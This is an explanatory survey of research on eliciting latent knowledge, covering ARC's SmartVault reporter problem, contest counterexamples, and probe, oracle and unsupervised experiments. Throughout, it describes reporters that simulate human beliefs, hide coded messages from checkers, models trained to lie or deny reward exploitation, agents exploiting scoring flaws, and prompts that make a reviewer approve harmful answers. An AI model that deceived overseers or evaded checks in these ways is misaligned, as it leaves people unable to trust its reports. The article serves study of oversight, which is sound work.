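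A simulator could learn to pass this check too. It would start from the human's answers, look for correlations that a checker would find suspicious, and adjust its answers to remove them. This requires identifying where people's probabilities are wrong, but a model only slightly better than theirs might be enough. If the human model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might identify many of the errors with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires. The reporter could even overcorrect, making its answers look more consistent than truthful ones.

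If the checker compares randomly chosen cases, the reporter doesn't know which other answers it has to match. Two suspects questioned in separate rooms similarly have trouble keeping up a false story. Honesty might then be the easiest way to stay consistent, though Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight".

The Alignment Research Center was most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A translator's answers would fit this expectation because the predictor links the two facts, perhaps through a large weight between two neurons. A simulator's answers would fit because it searched for a story that people would accept. Turning this difference into a penalty requires a definition of a "reason", which the Center didn't have. It later described a related problem,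 formalising the presumption of independence, as central to its approach. Under this presumption, quantities are treated as unrelated until some argument connects them.

### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the first 30 proposals, which came from 25 people, eight of whom won a total of $70,000. For all 197 entries, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

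The centre gave prizes to proposals that got past all the counterexamples it had already listed, which didn't mean that the strategies worked. It then replied to each main family of proposals with a new counterexample.

Several entrants wanted to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, since a simulator's answers change only when the video does. But a reporter could earn this reward by using some of the predictor's activations as a random seed. If people who saw a certain video would put the chance of a hidden theft at 5%, the reporter could say "stolen" for one in twenty values of the seed. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state but not on whether a theft had occurred. In training, where people are sure of the answers, this would barely raise the reporter's loss.

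The most common prize-winning idea was to reward *useful* variation in the reporter's answers. A second AI would receive the answers and try to use them for a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. However, the reporter could pass information in code. For example, if the true answer to each of 20 uncheckable yes-or-no questions is "no" 99% of the time, truthful answers would carry only about 1.6 bits in total, while an agreed code could carry 20. Entrants proposed limiting the wording of answers and checking them against each other. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could still choose its answers freely on some details, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A rule against irrelevant questions would exclude that example, but whenever tampering is plausible, the video also leaves open whether it happened, so the reporter could use its answer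 about tampering as part of the code.

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then repeats the attempt, halving the time each time. The tenth attempt takes about 2 milliseconds and falls between two frames. Little has changed since the ninth, so a translator answers much as before, but a simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". However, a small change in the predictor's activations can correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

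Another group of proposals would train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors and penalise only the changes from one reporter to the next. The first predictor might be simple enough that training produces an honest reporter, and small updates might keep later reporters honest. This resembles a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that starts to model the world in a second way, for instance as cells instead of objects. The new method barely affects the forecasts at first, but the translator needs a whole new set of translations as soon as it appears, and adding a simulator for those cases could be simpler. The resulting reporter might be honest about some of the predictor's latent knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

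One proposal would make the predictor depend on honest translation. Partway through a forecast, the predictor would have to describe the situation to a helper AI that reasons as a person would, then use the helper's conclusions. A predictor that had only worked out what people would believe would learn nothing from the helper. But the predictor may have better ways to exploit the helper than telling it the truth. It could describe a room containing a computer whose output determined what happened next. The helper would then work out what the computer was calculating, which might be exactly the calculation the predictor needed, and the description would have almost no connection to the vault.

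### Editing the predictor's beliefs

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to define causal interventions on the predictor. A person questions the reporter about a case and then picks an answer to change, for instance from "the diamond is in the vault" to "the diamond is gone". The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, then recomputes everything that depends on the altered part. The person asks more questions and judges whether the answers are consistent.

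The hardest cases are ordinarily the ones people can't label, but here the person has stipulated the theft, so they know about it even if the video still shows a diamond. A simulator given only an ordinary-looking video would report that the diamond was safe, and the person could mark that answer wrong without needing an expert operator to carry out the theft.

The method needs a way to change one of the predictor's beliefs without disturbing the others. That would be easy if the predictor stored each fact in a fixed place, but if it stores facts wherever there is room, nobody could know in advance which part to change.

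The Alignment Research Center also described a reporter that cheats by treating one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If somebody has altered the signal, it reads the alteration as a coded message, such as "assume the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who has been told so. Writing a short message takes a much smaller change than altering all the predictor's information about the diamond. The search for the smallest change would therefore find the message, and the reporter's later answers would all agree with it.

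### What counts as a defeat

In the builder-and-breaker game, none of these counterexamples has to be likely. The builder may demand more detail or look for a contradiction, but if the breaker's story is consistent, the strategy fails. Christiano and colleagues compare the game's informality to that of a mathematician who leaves out steps they could fill in if asked. Christiano says in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's replies to early suggestions, that he is "only claiming that these failures are possible" and that the builder has the burden of showing otherwise.

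One of those replies concerns an AI that looks for tampering by searching for a short series of actions that would reveal something wrong. Such actions might themselves fake the evidence, so a state counts as suspicious only if the revelation takes fewer steps than faking the evidence from scratch. Suppose that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps produces a deception that takes *N* steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps reveal it. After 2,100 steps, revealing it takes 200, which is enough for an AI to fake the evidence from scratch, so the most thoroughly tampered vault would look the safest. Under the rules, a counterexample only has to be possible, and nobody has suggested that real tampering follows this formula.

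The main argument for such a strict standard is that a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people in important areas, with little warning and not enough time to find another. Researchers can't easily test for this on weaker models. But they can try out many strategies on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment, and each counterexample gives experimenters something specific to watch for. Another reason is that the standard might be attainable; Christiano put the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

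Still, a counterexample doesn't show how often a penalty would fail. The contest awards are a rough guide to how much must be assumed for the counterexamples to work. Proposals that failed under assumptions the Alignment Research Center had already made, such as the random-seed idea, got at most an honourable mention. The better proposals to help a second AI won prizes because defeating them required a further pessimistic assumption, that a reporter could easily hide a code in a believable story. Defeating a combination of penalties requires still more assumptions. For a simulator to get past the first four penalties together, the predictor must be short to describe but have a vast number of variables, and there must be cases in which the simulator can work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true.

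Realistic networks might also be easier to handle than the breaker's counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues think that if a penalty fails once a single tidy model reaches 10⁹ parameters, it might keep working in a messy network of up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those parameters would be used for other things. They call these numbers a caricature. If training selects a reporter that contains a translator but uses it only some of the time, developers might still be able to extract the translator and discard the rest.

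If they had to act with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties, data and architectures, and reject any plan that even one of them flagged. They reason that a reporter that fails on a new case has probably fallen back on what people would believe, so an alarm that people wouldn't have raised deserves attention. If ten reporters each caught 30% of hidden thefts independently, at least one would catch about 97% of them, but if all ten missed the same thefts, they would do no better than one. If each reporter also wrongly flagged 1% of good plans, again independently, the ten together would reject nearly 10% of good plans. The scheme would stop making sense if developers trained the reporters to disagree for variety, because an alarm would then be weak evidence of a problem.

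Researchers can measure whether real networks compute the truth early enough for a penalty on late variables to help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers some encouraging evidence. It studied language models that had learned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that simple probes could still recover the correct answers from activations in the middle layers.

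## Experiments with reporters trained on labelled examples

The quirky models resemble the toy environment that Yudkowsky proposed, because researchers planted a systematic error and then checked what a reporter learned. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues took eight existing language models and built 12 sets of two-choice questions. They fine-tuned, or further trained, each model on each set separately, which produced 96 quirky models. Every prompt contained the name Alice or Bob, and the training answers were correct for Alice but followed a wrong, fairly plausible rule for Bob.

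In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A model that has learned the task answers "true" to "45 + 32 = 77" for Alice and "false" for Bob, and does the reverse for "45 + 32 = 87". Other sets use simpler rules. For example, in a set about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

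The team trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts, using correct labels, and tested them on Bob's prompts. On Alice's prompts, the model is about to give the correct answer, so a probe can fit the labels by detecting either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. On Bob's prompts, a probe that detects the upcoming output would reproduce Bob's mistakes.

### How much of the truth the probes recovered

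The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For comparison, the team trained one probe to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, which set a floor, and another to give correct answers on Alice's prompts, which set a ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

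(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method read the activations for each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the team trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the position of the SmartVault's owner, who can label only simple cases in which nothing has gone wrong. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. More capable base models gave better results.

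Probes on middle layers usually reported the correct answer, but some on later layers followed the model's false output. These probes had picked up the wrong signal, even though the later layers still contained the correct answer. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own prompts scored 0.862 on the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

Developers would have to choose a layer without any labels for Bob's prompts. The team's rule is to choose the earliest layer where a probe scores almost as high on Alice's prompts as a probe at the best layer. If the best score were 0.90, for example, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88. The choice matters because a high score on Alice's prompts did not reliably predict a high score on Bob's.

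Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on the language model Mamba. Most language models are transformers, which can access every earlier word directly, whereas Mamba compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again scored above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones, and a transformer of similar size gave similar results, so the finding does not seem to be specific to transformers.

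### The true answer or the expected answer

A more recent experiment produced the opposite result in the late layers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) trained models on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. In the original version, lying to a rival earned 1.5 points and telling a rival the truth lost 2. The letter code for the answer changed on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by learning which letter the model was about to print.

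After training, Google's Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on final-layer activations from ally trials alone then scored 0.006 on rival trials, ranking almost every pair of cases backwards. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. They therefore still contained the true bit, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The first probe had evidently learned something closer to the answer that the game calls for, which is the same as the true bit on ally trials.

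The comparison is uneven because the second probe trained on about twice as many examples, including lies with correct labels. Developers who have not yet caught a model lying would have no such examples. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may only have been reading a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version lied reliably.

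Checking a probe on more trials of the kind it was trained on would not expose this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one wording of the instructions with another carried over from a different wording. Neither made any mistakes on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

This is the ambiguity Christiano and colleagues described, except that the alternative to the truth here is what the model will say rather than what a person would believe. The two experiments also gave consistent results on layer depth. In the models where the late-layer probe ranked cases backwards, the ally-trained probe typically read the bit correctly in earlier layers.

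### New kinds of falsehood

Bob's errors and the lies to rivals are narrow kinds of falsehood, and a reporter would have to recognise many kinds. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

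The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. The team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, the team counted that as a lie. A claimed doctorate is some evidence about the right answer, so a few of these cases may have been real changes in the model's belief, not lies. Still, telling people what they already believe is close to the behaviour a reporter is supposed to expose.

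The probes scored about as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, the team counted a true statement as the lie because the user expected a false one. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would therefore score 0, and a score near 0.5 suggests that the probe tracks a mixture of what is true and what the user expects.

Training one probe on all the sets together restored good performance on each of them. This is an encouraging sign that the activations contain the relevant information, but the training required labelled examples of every kind of lie. The owner of a diamond wants to know the literal truth, and the combined probe can't be detecting that alone, because the labels in the pretend-dishonesty set are reversed.

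Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after chat training, which turns them into assistants. In the larger Llama model, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it. If the trend holds in other models, chat training makes sycophantic lies harder to detect with such probes.

A simple change of format degrades performance less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on plain text scored 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another on similar statements in a chat. The paper cautions that such probes may track how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. It also reports a separate direction in the activations, almost unrelated to the truth probe's, for falsehoods that people of a particular era believed. A network can evidently represent both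 what is true and what certain people think is true.

### Students that copy their supervisor

The experiments described so far used correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied what happens when some labels are wrong. The team trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the large one for an AI that knows more than they do. The team measured success on a scale where 0% means the large model does no better than the small one, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. The quirky-model team later adapted this measure.

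When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on 22 sets of language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task reward models are trained for.

The students did copy their supervisors' errors. On every type of task, they often agreed with their supervisor, and their rate of agreement was frequently higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10 points of that agreement must come from shared mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but identifying the peak requires the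 correct answers.

However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and adding a loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label, reduced copying further. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The student's performance depended heavily on how easily it could imitate the supervisor's errors. In one test, Burns and colleagues let the supervisor use only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student then did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student did much better, because it had no pattern to copy.

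Later work has refined this explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. It explains that the two have different knowledge, so the supervisor's labels can add to the student's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical student that inherits only the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to the same student. By that reasoning, a model with a detailed representation of how people think would filter out few human errors.

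Progress on the benchmark is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods on small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

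### Reporters that answer in words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to take another model's activations along with a written question and reply in text. The activations take the place of some words in the prompt. This oracle is closer than a probe to the general reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions that a model had received, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations, a task that needs no human labels.

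The tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model followed coded instructions without mentioning them. The oracle identified those in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. On one of the three secrets, however, the oracle did worse than a method that doesn't require reading activations, which is to start a sentence such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

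In another test, the team taught models facts about invented people, such as each person's favourite food and sport, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The low scores are partly due to the models under study, which themselves did little better than chance when the team rephrased the questions as yes or no. But the oracles also often guessed wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

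In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve these oracles. Much of their training data came from models' written reasoning. Another AI split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that might be answerable from the first half's activations but not from its text. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracles still invented details frequently. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts agreed on an answer, it was right 94.3% of the time, but only about a fifth of cases reached that level of agreement.

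An oracle can also answer correctly without reading any hidden knowledge. It may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would, a problem known as text inversion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the conversation alone is enough to solve existing benchmarks for such tools, and that the tools often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's. In the SmartVault, a reporter that reconstructed the video and described it would be a human simulator. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) guards against this in tests such as identifying a writer's native language from an English essay. It first asks the original model directly, in 32 phrasings, to check that the knowledge is latent. The autoencoders learn to describe activations without labelled answers.

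### A reviewer inside the model

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to prevent the reporter from imitating an observer. They added a small set of parameters to a model. These parameters stay off while the model answers a user, then switch on when it reviews its own answer with access to the activations that produced it.

To make the training data, the team gave a model the same task under two sets of instructions. For example, one might ask for feedback on an essay, and the other might add that the model should avoid upsetting the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both versions and wrote a review of each answer as if it were the model confessing what it had done. After filtering, the team had 28,321 examples of 11 kinds of misbehaviour. They reasoned that if someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the model would most easily learn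 to simulate that person. Showing Claude both versions resembles the proposal to have the SmartVault's operator label tampering that observers miss.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits invented flaws in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. It was also trained to deny doing so. The table shows how often different reviewers recognised answers with and without this behaviour.

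| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the extra parameters | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, reading the answer | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The same model, with the extra parameters | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The fairest baseline is the ordinary Llama, which caught nearly half of the exploiting answers from their text alone. The trained reviewer did much better, and many of its reviews correctly described the invented flaws, though no training example contained them. A version trained without any examples of reward exploitation or related misbehaviour also averaged 96.0%. These numbers come from one training run each, with the best of several instructions to the reviewer. If exploitation were rare, with only one answer in 100 exploiting a flaw, only about one alarm in six would be genuine.

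On another model, Qwen3-14B, the reviewer scored 90.6% on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training, while probes scored 81.0%. But it was very poor at spotting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to report. Sometimes the reviewer described an exploit accurately in its written review but still passed the answer as legitimate.

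The team also used an automated attacker to search for prompts that would make the reviewer approve harmful answers. When the attacker targeted the reviewer directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the reviewer's instructions stopped 50 attempts on a Qwen model, but none of the wordings the team tried protected a Gemma model.

### How close these tests come to the human simulator

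The probe experiments mostly test whether a reporter tracks the truth or the model's own output, whereas a human simulator tracks a person's beliefs. Bob comes closest to such a person, but his rules are much simpler than human judgment. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers, and these probes still predicted his answers in Alice's prompts. The models therefore represented both Bob's mistakes and the truth, and a probe could learn either from suitable labels. This makes a human simulator more plausible, although the middle-layer results suggest that simple probes often learn the truth when the labels fit both.

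The weak-to-strong experiments do include a labeller that makes mistakes, but Burns and colleagues think imitating those mistakes was probably too hard in their setup. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but not to predict a smaller model's mistakes. Future models may be much better at predicting what people will say, so the finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not carry over to human labels.

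They also worry that their tasks were too easy because the student had already seen much of the elicited knowledge in text that people wrote. To check this, they used a weak image classifier to label photographs for a stronger vision model that had learned from images alone, without labels. The student recovered between 41% and 58% of the gap, depending on its design. This was only a partial check, because the answers were still ordinary categories that people recognise.

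Split Personality Training comes closest to a case where the model knows something its labeller does not. Claude wrote the training reviews without examples of the invented flaws, and the model could still describe them. But researchers had planted those flaws, and people could easily understand them. Many of the model's own reviews named a fictional Oxford study, which suggests that the model had stored the facts in words and needed little translation to report them.

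A closer test would use real human mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise strong models. Adults could then check the answers to find out whether a reporter had learned how the children think or how to tell the truth. This design would not work for facts that no adult knows, because nobody could grade the answers.

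## Signals that need no human labels

When nobody can grade a reporter's answers, researchers can still look for properties that true beliefs must have. For example, if a statement is true, its negation is false, no matter who judges them. ARC's consistency penalty would have added checks of this kind to training on human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A reporter trained this way gets no reward for copying people's mistakes, such as the 50 labels in which people mistook a glass replica for the diamond.

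### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe using only a list of yes-or-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", the model reads two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The probe converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

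*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, which penalizes a probe that answers 0 to everything. The second is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero, which rewards confidence and penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25, and answering 0.9 to both would give 1.45. The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which here is an 85% probability that cats are mammals.

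A probe that only detected whether a text ended in "Yes" would have a loss of zero. To prevent this, the team subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The loss also doesn't determine which answer means "true". If the probe gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss would still be 0.05, but the probability that cats are mammals would be 15%. In tests, the team used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which requires some knowledge of the right answers. The team suggests that conjunctions could settle the direction without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" produces a false statement, so the group that these conjunctions fall into must be the false one.

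The team tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those sets, CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two methods. In another test, the team began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of its CCS probe rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS works when a model's output is wrong comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

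### A short list of candidates

People knew the answers to all these questions, so a probe that detected what a human would say could have scored as well as one that detected the model's own view. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, acknowledged this and guessed that language models of the time might represent only what humans would say. But he argued that developers could separate the two in a more capable model.

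He expected such a model to represent only a few features that behave like truth. Tracking whether a statement is true, and whether people would think so, helps a model predict text, but tracking whether one particular celebrity would think so rarely does. Developers could list these features by running a method like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for one uncorrelated with those already found. They could then ask the model questions that no human can answer. On these questions, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be far from 50%. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts would be enough to pick one feature out of a list of 1,024.

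A hidden theft isn't a hard question in this sense, because people who watch the doctored video are almost certain that the diamond is safe. The argument still works, because developers could identify the human feature on other questions and then ignore it in the vault too. But this requires that the list include the model's own belief and that no other feature on it be equally confident. The opinions of an overconfident commentator, for example, would also pass the test.

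### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* always gives one probability of 1 and one of 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any such probe and any pattern of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss, provided that a slight bias in the original loss formula is corrected first.

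The same problem arises in the SmartVault. After a hidden theft, a direct translator might give a probability of 0.001 to "the diamond is there" and 0.999 to "the diamond is gone". A human simulator would give the reverse, and the loss would be 0.000001 in both cases.

These theorems show that unwanted probes exist, but not that a simple probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by giving film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and using CCS and two standard methods of grouping data to tell positive reviews from negative ones. All three worked well on ordinary prompts. When the team added a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", after the proposed answer in each prompt, accuracy fell to chance. The two standard methods separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes.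 A probe that only recognised "Banana" would give the same probability to both texts in a pair and have a high loss, so these CCS probes must have combined the added word with the proposed answer.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose opinions everyone copies, and ended with her view of the review. The methods then predicted Alice's view instead of whether the review was positive. The team cautions that the probes may not have represented her beliefs, because they could have got the same result by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the proposed answer.

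That explanation does not apply to another experiment, in which the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. It did not state her view of the new text. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. They differed from the successful probes only in their random starting values. The other two methods stayed accurate. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of the team's experiments.

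Farquhar and colleagues also argue that there are many candidates. A model would predict text from the internet better if it represented superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Adding more rules of logic might exclude "Banana", but not the beliefs of a person who reasons consistently.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions by sorting the pairs of activations into groups and normalising each group separately. This may remove a feature that varies between groups, but the method still relies on truth being the most prominent remaining feature.

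### Searching for labels that predict one another

Jiaxin Wen, whose earlier study found that RLHF made models more convincing but no more accurate, later worked on a way to train them without human judgments. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It has a model label a list of statements as true or false, then fine-tunes the model on its own labels. The score of a set *D* of statements *x_i* with labels *y_i* is

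*U*(*D*) = α Σ log P(*y_i* | *x_i*, all the other labelled statements) − *I*(*D*).

To calculate the first term, the method measures the probability the model assigns to each label when all the other labelled statements are in the prompt. If every label follows one concept that the model has learned, such as whether a sum is correct, each label is easy to predict from the others. But labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. The second term, *I*(*D*), therefore counts contradictions, such as marking two solutions to a problem as correct when they give different final answers.

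There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search typically begins with eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* decreases during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept when *T* is 10, but only an 8% chance when *T* is 2. The higher values of *T* early on let the search escape from a poor set of labels.

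Resolving contradictions requires a separate step because the score barely penalizes them. The team starts with α = 50, so raising the probability of a single label from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 20 to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama models that had no training beyond predicting text:

| Task | What the model judges | Asked directly | CCS | ICM |
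|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | Whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer is true, where people often hold misconceptions | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM did about as well as training on correct labels, and on Alpaca it did better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The team also tested ICM on judging which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which the model was better than people. ICM was about 80% accurate, compared with 60% for human annotators.

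### A reward model without human preferences

To train a reward model, the team then had Claude 3 Haiku label 6,000 comparisons between responses using ICM. They trained an initial reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of about 400,000 comparisons, and trained the final model on the result. It scored 75.0% on a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels for the same data.

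Each reward model was then used to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons. The judge was the reward model used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this result mostly measures whether the assistant behaved as a conventional reward model would prefer. It doesn't test whether the new reward would detect a bad outcome that people had missed.

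A later experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet was less favourable to ICM. A reward model trained with ICM on 5,000 comparisons beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 points, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can't elicit abilities the model doesn't already have.

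ICM also can't find a concept that isn't salient, meaning prominent in how the model understands the task. In one test, the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing about judging poems suggested that rule. People would still have to say what the labels should mean and check that the model had understood them.

### Easier methods and harder tests

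Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that simpler methods could match much of ICM's success. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between asking it directly and showing it many examples with correct labels. These examples probably helped by making the task clearer. Reusing the model's own answers as examples and removing contradictions recovered 83–100% of the gap. The team had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt on Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished.

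The team also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test, the one closest to the problem of human misconceptions. The rule for contradictions grouped each question's answers by whether they were true. One question asks for Europe's biggest city that isn't a national capital. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule required the same label for all four. A model that knew London was a capital would then also label Saint Petersburg correctly. This may have inflated ICM's score of 90.9%, but probably doesn't explain all of it, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule.

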